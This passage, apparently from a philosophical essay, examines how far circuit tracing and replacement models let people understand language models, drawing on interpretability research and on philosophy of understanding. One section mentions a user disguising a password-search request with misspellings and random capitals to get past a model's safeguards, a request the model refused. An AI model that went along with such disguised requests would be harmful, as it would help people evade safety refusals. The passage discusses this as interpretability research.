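Suppose, using invented numbers, that the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from error terms. The feature gets 60% of its input from the prompt and 40% from error terms. The output has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) ÷ 1.8, or about 0.71. When researchers prune a node, they count its contribution as an error, which lowers the score.

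For one prompt that asks for an acronym, they pruned the same graph to four sizes. The last column gives the maximum possible number of edges at each size.

| Nodes | Completeness score | Possible edges |
|---|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 | 1,485 |
| 27 | 0.58 | 351 |

The first cut removes 99 nodes and lowers the score by only 0.04. The last removes 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. A person could probably go through 27 nodes one by one and keep them all in view, but a graph that small misses over 40% of what the score measures. The table doesn't show the right place to stop, and Ameisen and colleagues say they chose their default thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making graphs manageable.

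The completeness score shouldn't be read as a percentage of understanding, because it gives partial credit for a path that starts in an error term and later passes through known features. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error term. In the invented example it would be 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. On another prompt, the cross-layer transcoder and separate per-layer transcoders had nearly equal completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

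Graphs for other kinds of network can be even larger. *DifFRACT* examines an image generator, and each of its graphs explains only why one feature is active at one place in the image and at one step of the generation process. For features in the part of the network that handles the image, the median graph had 10,356 nodes. Merging the copies of each feature at different places left about 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. Pruning then reduced the nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the edges by a factor of about 10, which still leaves roughly 400 nodes and around 30,000 edges or more.

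*DifFRACT* built about 150 graphs and examined 50 to 100 nodes in each. This was reasonable because the aim was to find hypotheses to test by intervening on the network, but it means nobody surveyed the graphs, even locally. The tests support particular paths and give little reason to trust the parts of the graphs that weren't inspected.

### What happens inside a supernode

The diagrams that readers see are much smaller than the pruned graphs, because researchers merge features that play the same role into supernodes. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, describes a similar "mesoscopic" kind of surveyability, between local and global, in which a person grasps elementary steps in groups with the help of geometrical intuition. A reader who sees an arrow from "Digital" to "say DA" seems to grasp the circuit's steps in this way.

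Whether a reader is justified in treating a group of components as one step depends on what they know about the group. Someone who knows how a half-adder works can count it as one step. The researcher who looked at all three "Digital" features and saw that they affected the same later nodes in the same direction can also treat them as one. A reader who has only the label is relying on the researcher, and the grouping hides the part of the circuit that the reader hasn't surveyed.

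Mathematicians also rely on work they haven't checked when they cite a lemma, a smaller result proved separately. But a lemma has an exact statement, and later steps use only what it states. A supernode has a short label that doesn't specify how its members behave when they disagree. Summing its members' effects can also hide such disagreements. *DifFRACT* notes that merging a feature's copies preserves their total effect exactly but can hide cancellations. If a feature contributes +3 at one place in the image and −3 at another, the merged node has a total effect of zero, although both effects are real.

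Ameisen and colleagues didn't try to quantify how coherent their supernodes are, and left readers to judge. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams capture, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but boring, such as features for "this is a math problem" in an addition prompt. A low score would therefore be misleading, since it would reflect the omission of parts that every reader takes for granted.

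That is a good reason not to demand a perfect score, but a weaker reason to have no score at all. Without one, a reader can't tell a diagram that omits only boring parts from one that omits half of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of similar prompts and setting aside the features that are active on all of them. One could then measure how much of the rest the diagram explains.

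Supernodes help with global surveyability, since few people could see the overall plan of the acronym circuit in a graph of 55 nodes. They provide local surveyability only to someone who opens them and checks the nodes inside.

### Networks with almost no connections

Another approach is to train networks to have small circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many other neurons.

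They then gave each model 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when they froze everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Each node is a single neuron or channel and each edge is a single weight, so these circuits are made from the network's own parts rather than those of a replacement model.

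The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. To close the quotation, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit is surveyable in both of Bassler's senses, because a reader can check every weight and also see why the parts together produce the correct closing mark.

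A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list is 40 tokens long, the average drops to 0.05 and the model should wrongly predict one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model and found that long lists did cause this error, and also caused it in dense models of similar ability.

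We would hope for this kind of success from a surveyable circuit, because the mechanism as a whole implies a mistake that no single part reveals. But the published diagram of the bracket circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is simplified too. It leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 edges between them. The researchers had also merged some nodes that seemed redundant. They warn that merging nodes can hide superposition, though they think it was harmless in this case.

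Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they had chosen for their apparent simplicity. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

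*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained on their own, which is not true of dense models. This improves local surveyability, but a reader with an explanation for each of a million weights would still need to know how the weights work together.

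### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

When researchers find a large circuit, they want to know whether a smaller one exists. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, show that this is often extremely hard to determine. They study networks that consist only of an MLP, and call a circuit sufficient if its neurons alone reproduce the network's output.

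A sufficient circuit is minimal if no part of it is sufficient alone, and minimum if no smaller sufficient circuit exists anywhere in the network. Suppose neurons A, B and C are sufficient together, but no one or two of them are. They form a minimal circuit, but not a minimum one if neurons D and E are also sufficient together. Someone who prunes until every further cut breaks the circuit may therefore have missed a smaller one.

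A network with 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, too many to test one by one. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the search for circuits are NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. The search remains hard in networks with few layers, and many versions remain hard even if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

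These results concern the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to analyse. Adolfi and colleagues doubt this, because existing search methods already give conflicting or unfaithful circuits in practice. They also propose a more modest goal of finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to the circuit. Such a circuit can be found by removing neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks, then putting the last one back. This is quick, but the circuit may still contain any number of unnecessary neurons.

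The results matter for surveyability mainly when a circuit is large. The 9-edge circuit is small enough to read, so nobody needs a proof that it is the smallest. But when a circuit has thousands of edges, the network may still have a short explanation that nobody can find.

### Networks or notation

A circuit can be unsurveyable because the network does something complicated or because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. There is evidence for both. As an example of the second, the average path from input to output on one prompt about capital cities had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders for each layer but 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder, even though the network was the same. The network that multiplies modulo 113 also looked messy until researchers described its numbers as powers of 3.

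Preliminary results on two easy tasks suggest that at least some of the complexity of dense circuits comes from how we describe them. Gao and colleagues' comparison of sparse and dense models seems to count against this, since they used the same kinds of nodes and edges for both and still found a 16-fold difference. But a dense model may perform the same simple steps in a form that is hard to read in this notation, and a better notation might make them clear. To explore this, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

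Better notation can't remove all of a circuit's complexity. A network that has memorised the capitals of 200 countries must store about 200 separate facts, and no choice of units will turn them into a short rule. A person could still understand how the network looks up a capital without checking every entry, in which case the circuit would be globally surveyable but not locally. A behaviour with no such general method would be more worrying. Gao and colleagues consider it possible that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Nobody has shown this, and it would be hard to show because minimum circuits are difficult to find.

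### Proofs that machines check

Mathematicians now deal daily with the gap between checking a proof and understanding it. A program can check a 2005 version of the four-colour proof from beginning to end, so people need to trust only a small, simple checker and not all the software that helped find the proof. In 2026, AI systems produce proofs of open problems, and proof checkers confirm that many are correct. Mathematicians accept the theorems but still say that understanding is the goal.

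People said much the same about the four-colour theorem. Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. Two decades after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood". A 2009 blog post, *The Four Color Theorem*, still asked whether there is a proof that people can check.

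Weatherall and Wolfson go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, describe what else a reader needs. They hold that people understand a proof when they can rationally reconstruct its plan. The circuit for quotation marks has something close to a plan (find the opening mark, note its type, and copy it), although training doesn't give a network a plan in the sense in which a mathematician has one.

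In machine-checked mathematics, a program verifies every step of a proof, but there may be nobody who understands the proof's overall plan. Most circuit research has the opposite problem. A reader can grasp the plan of a simplified attribution graph in minutes, but no program has checked that the plan accounts for the network's answer. Perturbation experiments test parts of the plan on particular prompts. A program could at least remove from the network everything that the diagram leaves out and measure how much of the behaviour remains, as Wang and colleagues did for their 26 attention heads. Readers would then know how much of the answer the diagram explains, though the diagram would be no easier to understand.

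## Factivity: understanding a network through an imperfect replacement model

A diagram could be wrong about the steps a network takes even if a program confirmed that the diagram accounts for most of an answer, because it describes a replacement model that imitates the network imperfectly. Whether a person can understand the network through a partly false model depends on how much truth understanding requires, which philosophers discuss as the question of factivity.

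### How much truth understanding requires

Knowledge is factive, meaning nobody can know that a train left at 8:15 if it left at 8:20. On a strictly factive view of understanding, people understand why something happened only if everything in the account they rely on is true. A quasi-factive view requires only the central claims to be true. On a non-factive view, even central claims can be false, as long as the account succeeds in some other way.

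The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends a non-factive view by pointing to idealisations, which are deliberate falsehoods in scientific models. One of her examples, which Fleisher also uses, is the ideal gas law:

pressure × volume = amount of gas × R × temperature

Here R is a constant. The law treats molecules as perfectly elastic balls that take up almost no space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law seem to understand gases better than before. Elgin concludes that a falsehood can be a proper part of understanding.

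Physicists also know when the ideal gas law is inaccurate, because the van der Waals equation corrects for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, both equations give a pressure of about 1 bar. In a quarter-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62.

Philosophers who hold that understanding requires truth have several replies. Kvanvig allows falsehoods at the edges of an account but not at its centre. Strevens thinks that a physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero is telling competent readers that the attraction makes no difference worth mentioning in this case, which is true. Khalifa asks for approximate truth, and the ideal gas law is approximately true of thin gases.

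Henk de Regt and the philosopher Victor Gijsbers would require an account to be effective rather than true. An account is effective if using it tends to lead to good scientific results, such as correct predictions, practical applications and fruitful ideas for research. Newton's theory of gravity is effective, although physicists no longer believe that gravity is a force acting instantly across empty space.

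A strictly factive view would make it very hard to understand any large network. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) describes a dilemma due to Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz: people can only comprehend deep networks through simplifications, and simplifications aren't entirely true. The quasi-factive view and the effectiveness view can both allow understanding through simplifications. A quasi-factivist has to check whether the errors affect the central claims, while de Regt and Gijsbers would look at what researchers can do with the account.

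### Measuring the gap

Ameisen and colleagues measured in several ways how far their replacement models depart from the originals. The simplest measure is how often the replacement, run on its own, predicts the same next token as the original. The largest replacement for their 18-layer model did so on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because the researchers kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a much higher rate, 98.7%, for a different small model on prompts from the study's own task. The two figures aren't comparable because the models and prompts differ, and a match rate means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used.

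Reconstruction error is the squared difference between the MLPs' real outputs and the transcoder's imitations, divided by the squared length of the real outputs. For example, if the real output were (3, 4) and the imitation were (3, 3), the squared difference would be 1 and the squared length of the real output would be 25, so the error would be 4%. The average error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the replacement model runs on its own, errors in early layers feed into later ones. This helps explain how the 18-layer model's replacement can have an average error of 11.5% and still predict a different token from the original half the time.

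A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) removed a part of the training that helps the transcoder's outputs work with the layers after them. The reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's token probabilities moved further from the original's. Conversely, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction for the result. This gave token probabilities closer to the original's than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately.

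Neither measure tests whether the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues call that mechanistic faithfulness, and they test it by making the same small change inside both models and comparing what happens in later layers. For this they use the corrected replacement model, with attention fixed in both. They report the cosine similarity of the two effects, which is 1 if the effects point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. One layer after the change it was about 0.8, and the squared error was about 0.4 of the size of the effect. These figures fit together. If the cosine similarity is 0.8, then even a replacement model that got the size of the effect as nearly right as possible would miss this share of it:

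1 − 0.8² = 0.36

The replacement model gets roughly a third of the effect wrong after one layer, and the errors compound over later layers. It gradually becomes less accurate about the direction of the effect, but it can be badly wrong about the size, and larger transcoders did worse on this.

The evidence is more favourable for the influence of one feature on another. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in a graph and ranked the effects on later features. This ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking predicted from the graph, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which influences are strong, at least over short distances.

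Ameisen and colleagues also point out that some of their perturbation tests could hardly fail. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. With attention fixed, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the test uses the same fixed weights that produced the edge. The informative part of the test is the subsequent effect on C and the token.

### Why an exact match on one prompt proves little

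Error terms make the corrected replacement model match the original exactly on the prompt under study, but this match is weak evidence that the replacement computes what the original does. Suppose the original computes x² and the replacement computes 3x. For the input 2, the original gives 4 and the replacement gives 6, so the error term is −2. The corrected replacement, 3x − 2, is right at 2, but at 3 it gives 7 instead of 9. A replacement that always gave 0 would also be right at 2 after correction, with an error term of 4.

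Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that stays close to a more complicated function near one point. The comparison is a little generous, because a straight-line Taylor approximation has the right slope at that point as well as the right value, while error terms guarantee only the value. For example, the straight-line approximation to x² at 2 is 4x − 4, which gives 4.4 at 2.1, very near the true 4.41. The line 3x − 2 also has the right value at 2 but the wrong slope, and it gives 4.3 at 2.1. The edges of an attribution graph are claims about slopes, since they depend on how much one feature would change if another did. The exact match in value therefore doesn't support the edges, which are the explanatory part of the graph.

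### Copenhagen and Denmark

A cross-layer transcoder can also hide steps. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark", the transcoder merged the long chain of "Copenhagen" features into the first layer. Merging does no harm if later layers only strengthen the Copenhagen signal. But the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer shows steps that the cross-layer graph leaves out. The Copenhagen features also activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two concepts then strengthened each other over several layers.

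Ameisen and colleagues call this unfaithful only to the extent that the original model has the same chain. They are right to be careful, since the separate transcoders are replacements too. If the chain is real, what someone can learn from the cross-layer graph depends on their question. The graph correctly shows that the Copenhagen features led to the model's output of "Denmark", but it gives the wrong idea of how the model arrives at a country, because it shows one step where there is a loop. A quasi-factivist could say that the graph gives understanding of why the model produced that answer but not of how it did so.

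*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) argues that skipped steps are a systematic problem. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew its steps. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each on or off, and answers yes if exactly one of a and b is on and exactly one of c and d is on. The first layer checks each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table directly from the inputs to the answer. The real network cannot produce the answer without its second-layer neuron.

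This happens because the penalty that keeps features sparse depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths in each layer. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of 2, while four features that each write to one layer with that strength have lengths that add up to about 4. Training therefore favours early features that write to many layers, whether or not the original network works that way.

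This toy network is a problem for anyone who judges effectiveness only by predictions of outputs. The lookup table gives the right answer for all 16 possible inputs, but someone who relied on it would expect the second-layer neuron to be useless. Since a replacement can match every output and still lack a step, there is also reason to doubt one inference in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, which takes the 98.7% match to rule out the possibility that a certain kind of circuit was missing because of a poor decomposition.

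The evidence from real language models is less direct, and Lange and colleagues call it preliminary. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The cross-layer graph suggests that the model has memorised the text, while the other graph suggests that general features for lists of present-tense verbs work together with features for words about selling.

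Some of those verb features also respond outside the licence. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 prompts without such lists. Suppressing these features made the model rank "selling" above "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This favours the account with general features, but Lange and colleagues admit that the cross-layer graph may be right about this case, since nobody knows the true circuit.

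### The scrambled request

In another example from Ameisen and colleagues, the replacement model failed more obviously. A user asks Haiku for a macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with misspellings and random capitals, and Haiku refuses. The attribution graph shows features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but almost every node on the disguised words is an error node, so nobody can trace how the model recognised what the user wanted. Ameisen and colleagues think this may be because the text is so unlike the transcoder's training text.

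The graph makes no false claims about how Haiku processed the request, so even a strict factivist could accept the little it shows, but it doesn't explain the refusal. This is better than the Copenhagen case in one respect, because a reader can see where the explanation stops. But people disguise requests to get past a model's safeguards, so a method that stops working on unusual text may fail in cases that safety researchers especially want to understand.

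### Idealisations and plain errors

To defend replacement models by comparing them with the ideal gas law, one has to show that their falsehoods are of a similar kind. Scientists choose an idealisation deliberately and know roughly what effect it has. A replacement model departs from the original network in several ways, and only some of these are deliberate choices with roughly known effects.

| Departure | Did researchers choose it? | Do they know its effect? |
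|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns stay fixed | Yes | Partly. It hides any influence that works by changing attention |
| One feature stands for a concept that several layers amplify | Yes | Yes, if the later layers only amplify it |
| The transcoder's output differs from the MLP's | No | They know the size of the error but not what it contains |
| The transcoder skips a step | No | Usually not |

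Fixed attention is the closest to an idealisation like the ideal gas, since researchers chose it for a reason and know some of the prompts on which it fails. Reconstruction errors are ordinary inaccuracies, like those of a badly made thermometer, rather than idealisations.

But a falsehood doesn't have to be deliberate at first. Newton believed his theory, and physicists could treat it as a useful simplification only after they learned where it fails. Researchers could come to treat transcoders the same way if they found out which prompts and kinds of steps transcoders get wrong. The van der Waals equation, for example, shows where the ideal gas law fails. There is no similar formula for Haiku, but there is complete access to the original network, which physicists never have for the systems they study.

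### Two defences of simplified explanations

Fleisher defends LIME by pointing out that good scientific models also misrepresent what they explain. For instance, biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Both assumptions are far from true, but they remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction, which makes the long-term benefit of sharing easier to see.

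According to Fleisher, we have reason to regard a falsehood as an idealisation when it simplifies a successful model, when it marks a factor as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value such as zero, or when it removes real influences to highlight one causal pattern. These signs are fallible, and Fleisher grants that a plain mistake can also simplify a model.

Replacement models clearly simplify, and fixing attention brings out the causal pattern that runs through the MLPs. It is more doubtful that they flag which omitted factors hardly matter. A physicist who leaves out the attraction between molecules knows that it has little effect at low pressure. An error node marks what the explanation leaves out as unknown, and in the scrambled request this unknown part was the most important one.

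Fleisher's defence of LIME is also harder to apply to circuit tracing because the two methods answer different questions. A loan applicant who sees a LIME explanation wants to know which facts about them affected the decision. LIME's formula can answer that even if the bank's system never computes the formula, so its falsehoods don't concern what the applicant asked. A circuit is supposed to show how the network reached its answer. If the replacement model works differently from the network, the circuit's central claim is false, and a quasi-factivist shouldn't excuse that. Fleisher's argument defends a circuit diagram that leaves out minor features much better than one that invents or skips a step.

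Fleisher responds to remaining doubts by arguing that we should judge explanation models as we judge other scientific models, by their predictions and explanatory power. Fleisher admits that current methods often disagree about the same decision. The two accounts of the MIT licence disagree in this way, and so far the predictions favour one account without establishing which is right.

Oh defends simplified explanations on the grounds that scientists can learn from them. In Oh's account, understanding is "mediated", meaning that it comes from combining a model's behaviour, a method for interpreting it, knowledge of the field, and tests against the world. An explanation needs only "bounded factivity", or truth within limits that its users acknowledge. Oh's example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanation methods suggested that the best network relied on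 alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures, not on the beta cells that most theories of the disease emphasise. They also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers then measured how far the fat cells were from the islets and found that they were significantly closer in patients with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

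That finding would stand even if the explanation had misdescribed the network, because the researchers checked it against the tissue. Circuit researchers can't use this argument directly, since the network is what they want to understand. Oh limits the defence to supervised models that scientists use to study something else, excludes generative models, and suggests that explanations of a model's own behaviour may need to be more strictly factual.

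Bounded factivity is still useful for circuits if someone can state the bounds, but Oh leaves open how to measure them. A rough start for circuit tracing would be to trust claims about strong influences over a few layers, and to trust claims about longer chains only when researchers have tested them in the original network.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, doubt that such tests remove the problem. They compare a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study in place of a human. Conclusions about the replacement carry over to the original only if the two are alike in the relevant way, and matching outputs don't establish this, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. They accept that interventions help, since a badly wrong account would probably not have predicted how Haiku itself responded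 when researchers replaced its Texas features with California ones. But the features still came from the replacement model, so they think the test only reduces the problem.

This seems right, though more doubt remains about some claims than others. The Texas experiment is much stronger evidence that there is an intermediate step than that the features in the graph are the units Haiku uses.

Šekrst and Geld mainly criticize a newer tool in which one model describes an activation in English and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. They point out that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be false about what the activation does, much as a nickname can identify a person without being true of them. An account can thus be effective at one task and useless for explanation, so de Regt and Gijsbers's proposal works only if we first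 decide what the account must be effective for.

### Making replacement models more faithful

In a note he calls very preliminary, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) showed how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original network lacks. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, but made 5% of them the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature for that list. This made its activity sparser, since one feature could replace three, but the original network does not treat the list differently from any other. A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised the list.

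Olah proposes comparing slopes as well as outputs. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. In the original network, the first output depends only on the first input, but in the transcoder, on the repeated list, it also depended on the second and third. When Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the false feature disappeared, although some others remained slightly distorted. He doesn't think a perfect match is the right goal for real models. If a network spreads each concept over many neurons, some of its slopes will be side effects that a good explanation should leave out.

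Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison using real transcoders, each of which imitates a single layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the Jacobian of a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored only about 0.3 against the original layer's Jacobian. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely copy single neurons. The other features scored about 0.05 on their own. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons did at least as well as the whole transcoder.

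They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In the largest pair, with a million features each, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder. A feature that depends on these starting values is hard to defend as an idealisation, because nobody chose it. But features that recur aren't necessarily faithful. The training penalty that Lange and colleagues describe biases every cross-layer transcoder in the same way, so they might all skip the same step.

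Transcoders may still be useful despite these results. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders often had features for specific two-word phrases that no single neuron represented, though they are unsure how far the original model represents such phrases. They tested responses only to very small changes, and their evidence about cross-layer transcoders is preliminary. The strongest activations of neurons are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but the weaker ones are harder, so a more faithful replacement model may be less readable.

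Lange and colleagues suggest two possible changes to cross-layer transcoders. One is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that skipping steps would no longer reduce the penalty. The other is to let features write only to the next few layers. They hadn't tested either idea systematically. One reader of their work who had tried separate penalties on a Qwen 3 model reported little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

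## The feeling of understanding and its reliability

A reader who follows an attribution graph from "Copenhagen" to "Denmark" may feel that everything fits, and would probably feel the same if the graph had left out a step. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) distinguishes this feeling from understanding and treats understanding as an ability. People who understand something can control, predict or explain it, and can work out what would have happened under different conditions. The feeling often accompanies the ability, but either can occur without the other.

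### Trout's argument against the feeling

Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that scientists and laypeople accept explanations largely because they feel right. The philosopher Charles Peirce had compared accepting a good explanation to turning a key in a lock. Trout replies that alchemists surely felt the key turn too, as did the ancient physician Galen when he blamed melancholy on black bile.

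Trout argues that the feeling of understanding comes largely from two biases, hindsight and overconfidence. Hindsight makes an event look predictable once people know it happened. Before President Nixon's 1972 trip to China and the Soviet Union, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. They later asked the same people to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed the bias. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower ones to things they believed had not. Scientists are in much the same position when they explain a result they already know.

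To illustrate overconfidence, Trout cites a 1977 study in which people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, although those odds imply about 99%. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time. Physicists and economists show the same bias within their own fields.

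Trout thinks the feeling of understanding does harm because it may lead people to stop looking for other explanations. True theories can produce it too, and Darwin called natural selection "so satisfactory". But Ptolemy could just as easily have had the feeling about his theory, which put the earth at the centre of the universe.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Trout's figures come from forecasts and general knowledge. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments, published in 2002 by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, on how well people judge their understanding of mechanisms. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required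 knowing the mechanism, and afterward read an expert's explanation.

After each of these steps, participants again rated how well they had understood the item at the start. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped sharply each time, and that many people were shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker or absent when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes.

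That contrast makes the experiments better evidence than Trout's. Ylikoski points out that Trout cites no studies of explanation and relies on a general overconfidence bias, which other psychologists have challenged on methodological grounds. Rozenblit and Keil found an effect specific to explanations, so their finding would hold even if the general bias turned out to be an artefact.

Researchers disagree about what the drop in ratings means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. Participants may therefore have first rated the wrong kind of knowledge. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining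 an unrelated phenomenon can also expose the illusion, which suggests that finding a gap in one particular explanation isn't the only reason people lower their ratings.

These results complicate the psychological account, but they offer circuit researchers little reassurance. A reader can make the same mistake about a circuit, taking their knowledge of what it does for knowledge of how it works.

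### When the feeling is good evidence

Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, replies that Trout picks out spectacular failures. Ptolemy was wrong about the earth, but he was presumably right on countless ordinary occasions, for instance about why his horse was limping after a bad fall. Grimm also cites experiments in which people did well at finding causes. Children as young as two worked out which objects made a machine light up and play music. Adults worked out which of three imaginary aliens was reading the others' minds, doing fairly well by watching and much better when they could change the aliens' thoughts themselves.

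A list of false theories that felt right can't settle how reliable the feeling is, because that depends on how often true and false explanations each produce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of true explanations feel right and 30% of false ones do. If half of the explanations someone considers are true, then one that feels right has a 75% chance of being true:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

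If only one in twenty is true, the chance falls to about 14%. A researcher guessing what an unfamiliar feature means is probably closer to the second case.

Grimm concludes that the capacity to grasp causes is conditionally reliable. It works well when people have true background beliefs and use varied data carefully. False beliefs couldn't interfere in the blicket experiments because nobody has prior opinions about blickets. When the conditions aren't met, people only seem to understand, just as someone who "remembers" an alien abduction only seems to remember.

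Circuit researchers meet some of these conditions, since they can intervene on a network as the adults could intervene on the aliens. But their background beliefs are less neutral, because they expect a network's parts to represent things people can name, and they know which concepts they would use to do the task themselves.

In *Discussion note* (2004), Henk de Regt responded to Trout's challenge by defending a pragmatic kind of understanding that still matters for knowledge. Intelligibility in his sense depends on skill in using a theory, so other people can test it without asking how anyone feels. Neither he nor Trout, then, treats the feeling of understanding as the standard. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* notes that both identify understanding by what people can do, although Trout treats it as objective and de Regt lets it vary with context.

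Ylikoski warns that scientists can confuse understanding a theory with understanding the phenomenon it is about. They work hard to master the mathematics, and they may be right that they understand the theory. Similarly, a specialist who reads attribution graphs fluently is primarily skilled at interpreting graphs of a replacement model. To show that this skill extends to the original network, researchers have to test predictions about that network and intervene on it.

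### Why circuit stories are so satisfying

*The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) explains why people rely on the feeling of understanding. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people use a sense of clarity to decide when they have thought enough. But others can learn to produce that sense deliberately. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which seem to explain everything at once, and the simple metrics that institutions use to rank people.

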